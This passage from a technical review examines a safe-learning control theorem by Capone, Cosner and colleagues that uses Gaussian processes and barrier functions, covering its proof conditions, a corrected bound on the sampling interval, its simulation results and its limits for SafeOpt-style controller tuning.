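Step 3 is optimistic, as in GP-UCB, but it maximises safety. The proof assumes that at every state some action satisfies the safety condition with a margin ε. If the GP still cannot certify any action, its band must be wide at the action chosen, so the measurement there provides a minimum amount of information. The maximum information gain limits the number of such trials to some N. The state moves at a limited speed, so the barrier function can fall only a little during each trial. If Δt is short enough,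 the N trials end before the state reaches the boundary, and the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

The published theorem requires Δt to be greater than a certain limit, but the proof needs it to be smaller:

Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_ẋ N).

L_ẋ bounds the speed of the state, L_h bounds the slope of the barrier function, and L_α bounds the slope of the function that defines how fast the barrier function may fall.

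This removes the need for a certified action, but the user has to know more than in most of the seven cases: the correct kernel, a norm bound for each component of the dynamics, the margin ε, the three slope and speed limits, and a barrier function valid for the unknown system. The starting state must also be well inside the safe region.

N can be very large, because it grows at least with the square of β. Capone, Cosner and colleagues suggest that existing methods for uncertain kernels, including the 2022 hyperprior bound, would be easy to add. Replacing a multiplier of 2 with the 34.8 from the hyperprior theorem in the one-seed example would raise N at least 300-fold and shorten Δt by the same factor (own calculation). For rough kernels there may be no suitable N, because the paper's formula for choosing it requires the information gain to grow more slowly than the square root of the number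 of measurements. With a Matérn kernel, ν must exceed half the number of state dimensions, so it would have to be above 5 for the paper's drone, whose state has ten components.

Both tests were simulations with a sampling interval of 0.00001 seconds. The controller started with ten data points, which it used only to estimate the kernel's hyperparameters, so the theorem's assumption of a known kernel did not strictly hold. In the cruise-control run, the controller often found no certified action during the first six seconds, but always found one after that. In the drone run, it took about two seconds to reach that point. Neither system left the safe region in these runs.

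Capone, Cosner and colleagues then repeated each task 100 times at several sampling rates. At low rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than a version that tried random actions.

The method can be used only if a bad action causes harm gradually and the controller can replace it in time. SafeOpt usually treats a whole flight or treatment session as one measurement, and a bad setting may cause damage before that measurement is complete. An engineer could adapt the idea to controller tuning by monitoring each flight and switching back to a known controller when the drone starts to deviate. That would also require a guarantee that the backup controller can safely recover the drone from any state it might reach before the switch.
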